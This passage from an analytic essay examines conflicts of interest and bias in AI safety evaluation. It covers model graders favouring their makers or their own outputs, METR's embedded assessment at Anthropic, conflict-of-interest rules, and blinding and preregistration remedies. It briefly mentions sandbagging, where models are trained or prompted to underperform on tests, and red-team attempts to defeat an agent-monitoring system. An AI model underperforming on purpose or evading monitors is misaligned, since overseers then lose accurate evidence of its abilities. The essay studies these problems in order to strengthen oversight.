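Partiality ordinarily involves special concern for someone, and none of these experiments tests whether a model has any. Gert's definition of impartiality is less demanding: conduct must not depend on who gains or loses. By that definition, a grader that scored its maker's models more leniently would not be impartial, even if it had no concern for anything. "Affiliation bias" is the safer term, since it covers a shift toward one's own side whatever the cause. Even that term fits self-attribution awkwardly, because the model's "side" is then its own previous turn, not a company.

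A model grader gains nothing financially from its scores, but its maker's financial interest could still shape them, because the maker profits from good results and controls the grader's training. The grader is therefore less free of financial influence than the evaluator in the reference case. Finke and Casper consider three ways a model could come to favour its maker. The company might train the model to do so deliberately, cause the favouritism by accident (for instance by training on its employees' writing about the company), or produce a model that develops the goal of protecting its maker.

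There is some evidence that makers build in bias deliberately, but it is thin. In its published guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be cautious about harming the company's reputation, but that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, not criticism in the press. In the same document, Anthropic says it does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when helping users. An engineering head at xAI acknowledged that Grok's instructions had at one point blocked sources accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation. This shows that a maker's staff can build in such a bias, but not that they caused the one in the experiment.

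Incentives alone also seem unlikely to explain the results. Google, Meta and Alibaba have as much reason as xAI to want models that favour them, yet their models showed no favouritism. Self-attribution bias is even harder to explain this way, because a monitor that misses its own mistakes is a problem for the company that sells it. Training evidently matters, but nobody has shown how much of the bias reflects what companies want and how much is an unwanted side effect.

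### What helps

Khullar and colleagues found that developers can avoid most of the self-attribution effect by copying the action into a fresh conversation before asking for a rating, though this takes some extra computing. More thinking time did not reliably help. Hiding the author's identity should remove the effect of labels, but the content may still reveal the author. Even after writing style was removed, a simple program could match Chae's selections to the right model half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

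Instructions can also reduce self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang had models compare versions of 2,245 résumés. Most models strongly favoured their own versions over human-written ones. Telling them to ignore where a résumé came from, or adding smaller models and taking a majority vote, cut this bias by 17% to 63%. But preferences were much less consistent when models compared résumés written by different models, which is closer to comparing AI systems.

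A grader from another company has no tie to the developer, but it may have worse faults. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each grade all three companies' replies to simulated users, many of them in distress, for a total of 3,000 replies. Google's Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the other two graders did. But Gemini was lenient toward all three companies' replies, and adjusting for this with the study's published averages reduces the gap to about 0.4 points. By the same calculation, Claude, which Keeman and Keeman describe as mildly self-critical, scored its own replies about 0.8 points higher than its usual severity would predict. This may be because graders disagree less about good replies, but it shows that whether a grader appears fair depends on what its scores are compared with.

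Gemini's leniency was most worrying in its grading of replies to users in crisis. It marked 9.7% of them as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. A developer that saw such figures before choosing an outside grader could pick the one likely to give the result it wanted.

An obvious compromise is to use a panel of graders from several companies. In a study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among five model families was at least as accurate as its individual members and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety. Keeman and Keeman warn against averaging scores, because one lenient grader can pull up the result. Suppose three graders score a reply at 1, 1 and 5, and anything below 2 is a failure. The average is 2.3, a pass, but a majority vote would fail the reply, so the two studies are compatible. Neither averaging nor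 voting helps if most of the panel has the same blind spot. Pombal and colleagues also reduced the bias by dropping questions on which the judges disagreed, but in a safety test those may be the close cases where an answer matters most.

Human ratings can reveal errors that a whole panel of models shares. Keeman and Keeman compared the models with a psychologist on 173 replies and found that Gemini scored the handling of crises 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did. They then trained a small open model to match a target based on the psychologist's ratings. Its agreement with that target on whether a user was in crisis rose from 0.65 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though it became slightly worse at judging advice and boundaries. The psychologist, the only person whose ratings informed the target, worked for the same laboratory and had helped design the test.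 A developer that calibrates its grader against its own staff's ratings would have the same problem, because the grader would learn any leniency the staff share.

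## Independence, and which ties the rules count

If a company's staff and its models can share a leniency, the obvious remedy is to bring in outside testers. Developers usually call them "independent", and in 2026 several outside organisations began working inside AI companies under that label. But an evaluator can be independent only in the sense of lacking certain ties, and existing rules cover some kinds of tie much better than others.

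### Independence and impartiality

Independence is the absence of specified ties between an evaluator and a developer, such as shares or an employment contract. Impartiality means judging without being influenced by who gains or loses. Either can exist without the other. A retired engineer who has never worked for an AI company is independent, but may dislike the industry too much to be impartial and see every odd result as a danger. The salaried evaluator in the reference case is not independent, but might still be impartial and give exactly the verdict a stranger would give.

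Outsiders can check independence directly by reading a contract or a list of shareholders, but they can only infer impartiality from how someone decides many cases, preferably close ones. Rule-makers therefore regulate ties, hoping that people with fewer of them will judge more fairly. This works only if the rules cover the ties that sway people.

Anthropic's definition of independence covers only equity and financial or operational dependence, so an evaluator who shared a flat with one of the company's engineers could pass. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is broader. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a passage that tells METR staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, imagine publishing them, and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. Under this test, friendships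 and past jobs can count as conflicts as easily as shares can. The test's weakness is that people affiliated with METR have to guess how outsiders would react.

### METR at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In a passage quoted by Gyges, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a six-member team from METR. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of its risk analyses.

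METR published its main report on Anthropic on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, so the assessment had begun two months before Anthropic announced the new access. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

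METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It can afford to refuse them because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before its August funding update. Apart from the tokens, METR seems to have few financial reasons to please Anthropic.

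The terms of publication gave the company more influence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but the public version omitted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

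Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers therefore have to take METR's word that it found no clear bottleneck. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A loyal evaluator and a hostile one could most easily disagree about this kind of evidence, which outsiders cannot see.

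Redactions on this scale can sometimes be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But that report was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and a study of how fast a company's research is going is bound to involve more commercial secrets.

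The evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job was on this team, which was small enough for one person's opinion to carry considerable weight. METR disclosed the talks alongside its findings, although its checklist did not cover them. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers still have to decide how much to discount the result.

### What METR concluded, and what its disagreements prove

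METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's February report on the risk from automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review that took account of them. METR told readers to rely on the first review because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have recommended the second review, which was more favorable.

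In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She notes that Anthropic had just told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and she thinks the company had already met it. The threshold requires Anthropic to see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and to be plausibly able to attribute this to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra was giving a personal opinion, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted version.

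These were close calls in which a lenient evaluator could easily have agreed with the company, so they are some evidence of good faith. Wishful thinking is also less likely because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But it is hard to say which way a biased verdict would lean here. Finding that a model is dangerous usually hurts its developer. If a company is found to be improving its models twice as fast as before, that alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it may attract people who are about to buy the company's shares. METR published two weeks before Anthropic went public. I see no sign that the timing influenced the estimate, but a high figure does not prove that METR was willing to hurt the company.

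METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in both of its reviews of automated research, agreeing that the risk of catastrophe was "very low" in the first and "low" in the second. A critic could say that METR tends to dispute details and give way on what matters most, while a defender could reply that the risk really was low. The fact that no catastrophe happened doesn't show who is right, because a small risk usually doesn't lead to one.

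### OpenAI's assessors and Anthropic's paid evaluators

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November 2026. It chose four organisations, whereas Anthropic gave the closest access to a single team. Critics told NPR that the four had too little access to OpenAI's messages and staff. Using more organisations makes it less likely that one evaluator's habits will decide the outcome. Anthropic's arrangement should let the evaluators discover more, but it probably also creates more friendships between them and the company's staff.

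OpenAI has allowed closer work on narrower questions. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring, with a similar result. Loyalty is less likely to distort the results of such exercises, because an attack on a monitoring system either works or fails, though a loyal tester might still stop looking early.

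One of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, has a tie to a competitor. In his second post on the subject, Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire has a financial reason to judge OpenAI harshly, or at least to care about how OpenAI does. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced its work. People discussing conflicts of interest usually worry about leniency, but this tie would encourage harshness.

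Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while stating that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture had announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company regardless of the evaluation fee.

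Some evaluators consider payment from developers normal and healthy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in larger and better-established industries. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but laws limit whom auditors may audit and what other business they may do with a client, while AI evaluators mostly set such limits for themselves. Yet an evaluator that takes nothing from developers must find donors, who also have interests and opinions.

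### What the Forum's letter and standard cover

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published the most detailed rules so far. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, has more than 100 signatories and lists five conditions for placing evaluators inside developers.

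The independence condition mostly concerns money and control. Developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or offer any reward that depends on the findings. A fixed fee is therefore acceptable, but Accenture's wider partnership with Anthropic looks like the kind of business the signatories meant to rule out. The evaluator must keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate its potential conflicts of interest.

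Anthropic's agreements with METR did not all meet the condition on editorial control. When METR (2026) summarised a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, for example, Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved it. METR's approval was a safeguard, but a weaker one than full editorial control. The evidence also came largely from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests.

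The second condition is to use several evaluating organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them report disagreements with each other or with the company's employees. This is the only part of the letter that addresses shared beliefs, and it does not require anyone to declare theirs.

The third condition, openness, is that evaluators should be able to publish their methods, the terms of the evaluation and the kind of access they had, and to speak to the company's board without going through management. The developer may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" was broader. Its stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers, which might count as protecting either intellectual property or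 public safety. This suggests that the letter's limits would still permit a good deal of redaction.

Under the fourth condition, developers may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough that such conclusions don't threaten it. Under the fifth, evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including to the same physical spaces and to candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

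The first and fifth conditions conflict to some extent. An evaluator who spends months in the developer's offices, using its tools and talking to its researchers, will learn a lot that an outsider would miss. They will also start to see the models as the people who build them do. Moore and colleagues think being assigned a side may bias people in this way, even when nobody pays for the result. To protect inspectors' objectivity, the American nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at one power station, but the letter sets no similar limit for evaluators.

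Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts, including any equity stake a competitor holds in it. AEF-1 sets out some of its conditions as questions for evaluators to answer, and one under Section 2.4 is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

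| Kind of tie | AEF-1 | The September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Bars control by the developer; requires disclosure of competitors' stakes | Bars ownership, other significant business and rewards that depend on the findings |
| Employment | Asks about simultaneous work for the developer or a direct competitor | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Personal | General duty to disclose relevant conflicts | The same general duty |
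| Ideological | The same general duty, if a shared belief counts as a conflict | Several organisations with differing viewpoints |

The rules become vaguer further down the table. How vague a rule is depends more on how hard the tie is to check than on how strongly it is likely to influence the evaluator. Anybody can verify who owns an organisation, but a duty to disclose "relevant" friendships depends on the evaluator's opinion of what is relevant.

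State legislators have focused on the same ties, those of money and governance. California's SB 813 is a bill under which the state would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Its 2025 text called for conflict-of-interest rules covering those bodies' directors and donors, and it went further than many private rules by including donors. It also let the attorney general withdraw a designation if a material change compromised the body's independence from the AI industry.

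### Past jobs, friends and future access

Bak-Coleman's first post argued that the Forum's members were too closely tied to the AI industry to oversee it. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1, which the second post critiques. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the main policy for medical journals is about a page. Nearly all of its 39 references are on AI, and about a third are to the Forum's own circle. Bak-Coleman found no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

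The simplest complaint is that AEF-1 asks only about simultaneous employment. An evaluator who resigned from the developer last week, or who will start work there next week, can truthfully answer "No". Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts interests from the 48 months before submission. Besides the cases of Tom Cunningham and the METR evaluator in job talks, Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people. Hewitt is listed as a contributor to the company's report on its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o by Transluce, a research organisation.

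This criticism seems right. The Forum could close the gap by asking for former employees' start and end dates, which are as easy to check as a current employee's contract, and asking would not exclude anybody. The Forum could reply that the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts already covers recent jobs. But a specific question is harder to overlook, and METR's Frontier Risk Report did not list Cunningham's recent employment in its AEF-1 checklist.

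Personal relationships are harder to regulate. Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, leaves, founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then accepts a job offer from the sister while testing the company's product. No specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. The example is exaggerated, but its elements are familiar. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted.

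METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. But it states only in general terms that some of its staff have social ties to AI companies, so readers can't tell whether the person who interpreted a borderline result is a close friend of the person who trained the model. METR could give that information without publishing details of anyone's private life, for example by stating how many members of a team have a close relationship with the developer's staff and what those members did.

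Future access may be the most important of these ties for an organisation like METR. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from law. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitations has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer, even when no money is at stake. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025, so the relationship is ongoing. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot deal with this influence at all.

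The record is somewhat reassuring. METR severely criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic gave it greater access in the autumn. The terms also improved between two reviews that METR published about two weeks apart. For the October review of misalignment risk, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto over publication, and they relied solely on the company's internal report. But one company's tolerance in one year does not remove the incentive, because evaluators cannot know in advance how much criticism their host will accept.

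The letter's ban on retaliation helps with lawsuits and funding, but a developer can still choose a different evaluator next time without giving a reason. A stronger remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose. A government or an industry-wide body could appoint evaluators for fixed terms, so that no single verdict affected whether they were reappointed. Evaluators would then no longer need the developer's approval, though they would still have friends at the company.

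### Shared beliefs

More broadly, Bak-Coleman objects that many evaluators belong to a single social world. Much of the field grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and whose donors prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, for a university centre with effective altruist funding and for Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the same movement. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. METR's published list of supporters includes funds pooled by Longview. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil billionaires funded charities that set up the organisations checking oil companies.

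This criticism combines two complaints. The first is that some donors have invested in AI companies. Those interests are financial even when they reach the evaluator through a charity, and an organisation could ask its large donors to declare them. The second is that people who share an outlook will make the same mistakes, whoever pays them.

It is not obvious whether those mistakes would help or hurt the developer. People who fear an AI catastrophe have a reason to read a borderline result as dangerous, which a developer hoping to release its model would not welcome. They may also be inclined to believe that AI is about to become enormously powerful, which suits companies that sell it. And they may trust a developer more if its leaders share their fears. The same belief could lead an evaluator to judge a model too harshly and to accept the company's description of itself too readily.

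Shared outlooks also reduce the value of asking several organisations. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a common assumption about what a dangerous model looks like, the chance stays at 20%. The public will then find their agreement more convincing than it should.

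In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues found that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. This is plausible, because a belief cannot be measured or sold like a shareholding, and people keep their opinions when they leave an organisation. A rule that excluded people for their beliefs could also be abused, as critics of such rules in medicine have warned. It might exclude every expert, since almost everyone who knows enough to test an advanced AI system has a view on how dangerous such systems are.

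Critics have commitments as well. Bak-Coleman's first post refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity, so Bak-Coleman is hardly neutral on the question that divides evaluators from their critics. This doesn't weaken the facts about funding and careers, which readers can check, but it suggests that replacing evaluators with their critics would exchange one set of assumptions for another.

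Including people who disagree with each other is more promising than excluding people with beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligent AI soon, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting such forecasts, both signed the letter. They agreed on how evaluations should work, which is easier than agreeing on a result. A better check would be to have people with opposing expectations write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, then interpret the same data separately. If they reached the same verdict, a shared ideology could not explain it.

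### Whether disclosure helps

Most of these rules rely on disclosure, at least for ties they do not prohibit, on the assumption that readers who know about a conflict will allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had examined the jars closely. The researchers paid one group of advisers when the guesser was accurate, and two groups when the guess was high. The guesser learned how the adviser was paid in only one of those last two groups.

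| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high guesses, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by another $4, so the guesses ended up slightly higher than they would have been without disclosure, and less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to do so once they have given a warning. An evaluator who has declared a friendship at the front of a report might similarly feel less need to guard against its influence.

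The experiment involved money and one-off advice about coins, so it doesn't show that disclosing a friendship would make an AI evaluator more biased. Evaluators also have reputations to lose, and METR discloses conflicts as an organisation, so individual evaluators may be less likely to feel that they have already been honest. The finding about readers probably applies better to AI evaluations. A reader who learns that an evaluator was in job talks knows which way to adjust, but has almost no way of knowing how much.

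Readers may not adjust at all for a disclosed conflict of interest. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues ran a randomised trial at an American medical journal with about 1,500 submitted papers. Reviewers who received the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures gave the papers practically the same ratings as reviewers who did not. The reviewers were experts whose job was to find faults, so members of the public reading a summary of an AI evaluation are unlikely to do better.

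Disclosure seems more useful when people can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to reject it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure could similarly lead evaluators to give up shares or postpone job talks until the assessment is over. An organisation such as METR might also assign someone else to a project rather than publish an embarrassing relationship. Disclosure can do little about ties that nobody can give up in time, such as an old friendship or ten years spent in the same movement.

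An organisation can manage those ties by changing what the person does. Bak-Coleman describes a rule of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines on treating heart disease. A guideline panel member with a relevant tie to a company, including one that makes a competing product, may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations the tie affects. The panel can still use the member's knowledge, while people without the tie make the decision.

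## Bounded partiality in internal testing

The cardiologists' rule treats some decisions as safe for a partial person to make and others as unsafe. Bounded partiality applies the same idea to testing by leaving an evaluator free to favour the developer in some decisions and barring them from doing so in others. The definition of impartiality that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Gert allows for this, because it applies to one respect at a time. A bounded arrangement lists the respects in which the evaluator's conduct must not depend on whether the developer gains. Some of its limits are rules, which an evaluator could break, while others withhold the information an evaluator would need to favour the developer.

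"Bounded partiality" has no established use in writing about tests. The closest published term is "bounded partial category", from the mathematics paper *Local categories* (2025), in which "partial" describes functions that give an answer for only some inputs. A more relevant idea comes from moral philosophy, where some utilitarians think "a measure of institutionalized partiality" can be justified as a means to maximising welfare, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (1998). However, they are writing about how people should live, not who should score a test. "Bounded partiality" is therefore a label for proposals that usually go by other names, such as blind scoring and preregistration.

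### The argument and its premises

The case for letting insiders test within fixed limits has four premises:

1. A developer's own staff know most about how to test its systems.
2. Nobody can remove their partiality toward the developer.
3. This partiality does harm only at certain decisions.
4. The developer can fence those decisions off, by fixing them in advance, hiding information from the person who makes them, or giving them to somebody else.

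If all four are true, a developer should let insiders do the testing but keep them out of the restricted decisions. Nagel's division of moral labour is similar in that procedures supply some of the impartiality that individuals lack.

Developers' staff know the most about their own models, but not always about the dangers those models pose. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems, and says outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. The Forum's members are developers, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Even so, the paper accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. Thurnherr and colleagues give two examples from biology. Testing whether a model could provide detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require both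 extensive access to the model and classified information, and they would give that work to government bodies. Testing whether a model helps a novice use public information mainly requires an understanding of biology, so a developer's staff have no special advantage. Staff who know how to bring out a model's abilities may also know how to hide them. Developers can train or prompt a model to do badly on a particular test, which researchers call "sandbagging".

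It may be possible to remove an insider's partiality. Strict scoring rules seemed to reduce the bias of forensic experts who thought they were working for one side, and a company can choose evaluators who hardly know the people who built the model. But a reminder to be neutral made little difference to Spamann's law students, and the agents in Moore's experiment noticed only about a third of the gap between the two sides. The argument can rest on the claim that evaluators cannot tell how much of their own bias remains, which is weaker than claiming that nobody can remove it.

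The third premise is the weakest as it stands, because partiality can do harm at every step, including the ones that supporters of bounded partiality want to leave to insiders. A loyal tester who gives up on an attack after two days may miss a weakness that a less loyal one would have found in a week. The premise would be better if it were about how easily other people can repair the damage. Someone else can later try an attack that an insider neglected, and a successful attack counts whatever the attacker's motives were. But if an insider softens the verdict, other people may have no reason to check it, and they can't check it if the evidence is private. Partial people can therefore do less harm by searching for weaknesses than by judging them, provided somebody else actually searches too.

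Whether a company can keep insiders out of the decisions where their partiality would be dangerous depends partly on who writes the rules. A developer that writes its own rules can change them, sometimes for a good reason, such as when its tests have become too easy to distinguish between models. The decisions left to insiders also affect the ones they are supposed to stay out of. For example, a scorer who doesn't know which company built a model can still judge only the transcripts that someone chose to provide.

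Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company separates its scorers from its product team. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it described various parts of the process. The average was 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Three reports contained a little information on this and the other 17 contained none. Only three described the evaluators' backgrounds, although 12 gave some account of their expertise. These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how well anyone behaved, and METR's recent reports disclose much more. But a company that keeps its scorers separate without reporting it gets little credit for doing so, because readers cannot tell that it has.

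### Who should decide what

A developer could divide an evaluation roughly as follows:

| Step | What an insider may decide | What to fence off |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Advice on what tests can measure | The threshold and the method of calculation, fixed before any results |
| Choosing tests | Where to look for weaknesses | A minimum set of tests that outsiders have reviewed |
| Pushing the system | Prompts, tools and extra attempts | A minimum effort and a complete log |
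| Repeating or excluding runs | Which runs look faulty | One rule for reassuring and alarming results |
| Scoring | Answers to technical questions | The scores, given by people who don't know what they imply for the developer |
| Reaching a verdict | A separate, signed opinion | The application of the rule to the scores |
| Publishing | Which details might be trade secrets | The wording of the findings and the final say on redactions |

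Internal evaluators have the most freedom in choosing what to test, where their knowledge is most useful. Someone who watched a model being trained may remember that it once behaved strangely when it ran out of memory, which no outsider would think to test for. The evaluator may pursue such a hunch for any reason, including pride, curiosity or a wish to protect the company from an embarrassing surprise. A loyal evaluator might also avoid tests they expect to produce bad news, so outsiders should review the list of tests and add their own. The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of review most valuable early on, while the tests can still change. It also warns that reviewing a test's design cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the test is run.

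The insider also decides how hard to push the system, and too little effort is harder to spot than a missing test. The developer could help prevent this by setting a minimum, such as the hours of attempts its last model received or a fixed number of attempts after the most recent success. A complete log lets other people check whether the attempts were serious or bound to fail.

Thresholds are the easiest part to set in advance. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to preregister certain internal safety evaluations, recording the plan before running the tests. Medicine has some experience with preregistration. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when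 researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Treatment had also changed over the period, and ordinary care had probably improved, which may have made it harder to show that a new treatment was better. Still, the fall from 57% to 8% suggests that researchers had often used their freedom to choose which outcomes to count.

An evaluation plan for AI will go out of date faster than one for a heart drug. If a developer has to change its rule, it could announce the change before seeing the next results and report the verdict under both the old and new rules. Readers could then at least see whether the verdict depended on the change.

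Blinding helps most in scoring. A blinded scorer doesn't know the things that would make favouritism possible, such as which company built the model or whether a high score would delay a release. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 medical trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors, and found that the unblinded ones exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% on average. A developer can get some of this benefit by mixing its own model's transcripts with transcripts from older and competing models, removing the names, and having someone outside the team score them all.

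Physicists can hide a result from the people choosing how to analyse the data. In an experiment on the magnetism of muons at Fermilab, two people outside the research team set a clock to a secret frequency. The team needed the frequency to calculate its final result and learned it only after settling its method. An AI developer could do something similar when estimating how much AI has sped up its research. A colleague would add a secret number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every estimate, and the evaluator would see only the altered figures while choosing a method. If the threshold is two and the evaluator sees 2.2, the true estimate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.7, so the evaluator wouldn't know which choice would help the company. The colleague would reveal the number once the method is final.

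Blinding works for measurements but not for interviews, since an evaluator who hears an engineer say that AI has doubled their output knows what that implies. More fundamentally, blinding stops a scorer from treating one company's model more gently than another's, but it does not correct habits the scorer learned at work. A scorer who has learned that odd behaviour is usually a glitch will call it a glitch in every company's transcripts. That error would still favour the developer when its model is close to a threshold. To catch it, the developer needs scorers who learned their habits outside the company.

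Replication can catch some errors that remain. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of tests, but more often concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is an efficient use of their time, but they have to rely on the developer's own figures to tell which results are close. If an insider's choices lead the developer to report an acceleration of 1.7 instead of 2.1, assessors may overlook the result. They could avoid this by also repeating a few tests picked at random.

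The verdict should follow from the rule and the scores. Insiders may believe, perhaps rightly, that the rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case, so the developer should publish their opinion next to the verdict but not let it replace the verdict. Staufer et al. would accept evaluators' colleagues as reviewers of a final report if they had no earlier part in the evaluation. This would deal with people's attachment to their own work, but not with the loyalty to the company that reviewers and evaluators share.

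Even if an evaluator scores every transcript fairly, the company can undo that work by releasing only one reassuring sentence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An insider is well placed to point out which details a competitor could use, but should not make the final decision on whether to remove them. Someone who cannot gain from the company's reputation would have to make that decision, weighing the need for secrecy against the public's interest in disclosure.

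### Why more insiders are not a substitute

A developer might prefer to keep every decision in-house and have more people check the result. A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose a system's true risk exceeds the threshold by 0.5 units. Each reviewer estimates the risk with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 unit, and clears the system if the estimate falls below the threshold. The reviewers may also share a bias toward clearing the system, which lowers every estimate by the same amount.

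| Shared bias toward clearing | One reviewer wrongly clears it | The average of nine wrongly clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 62% |

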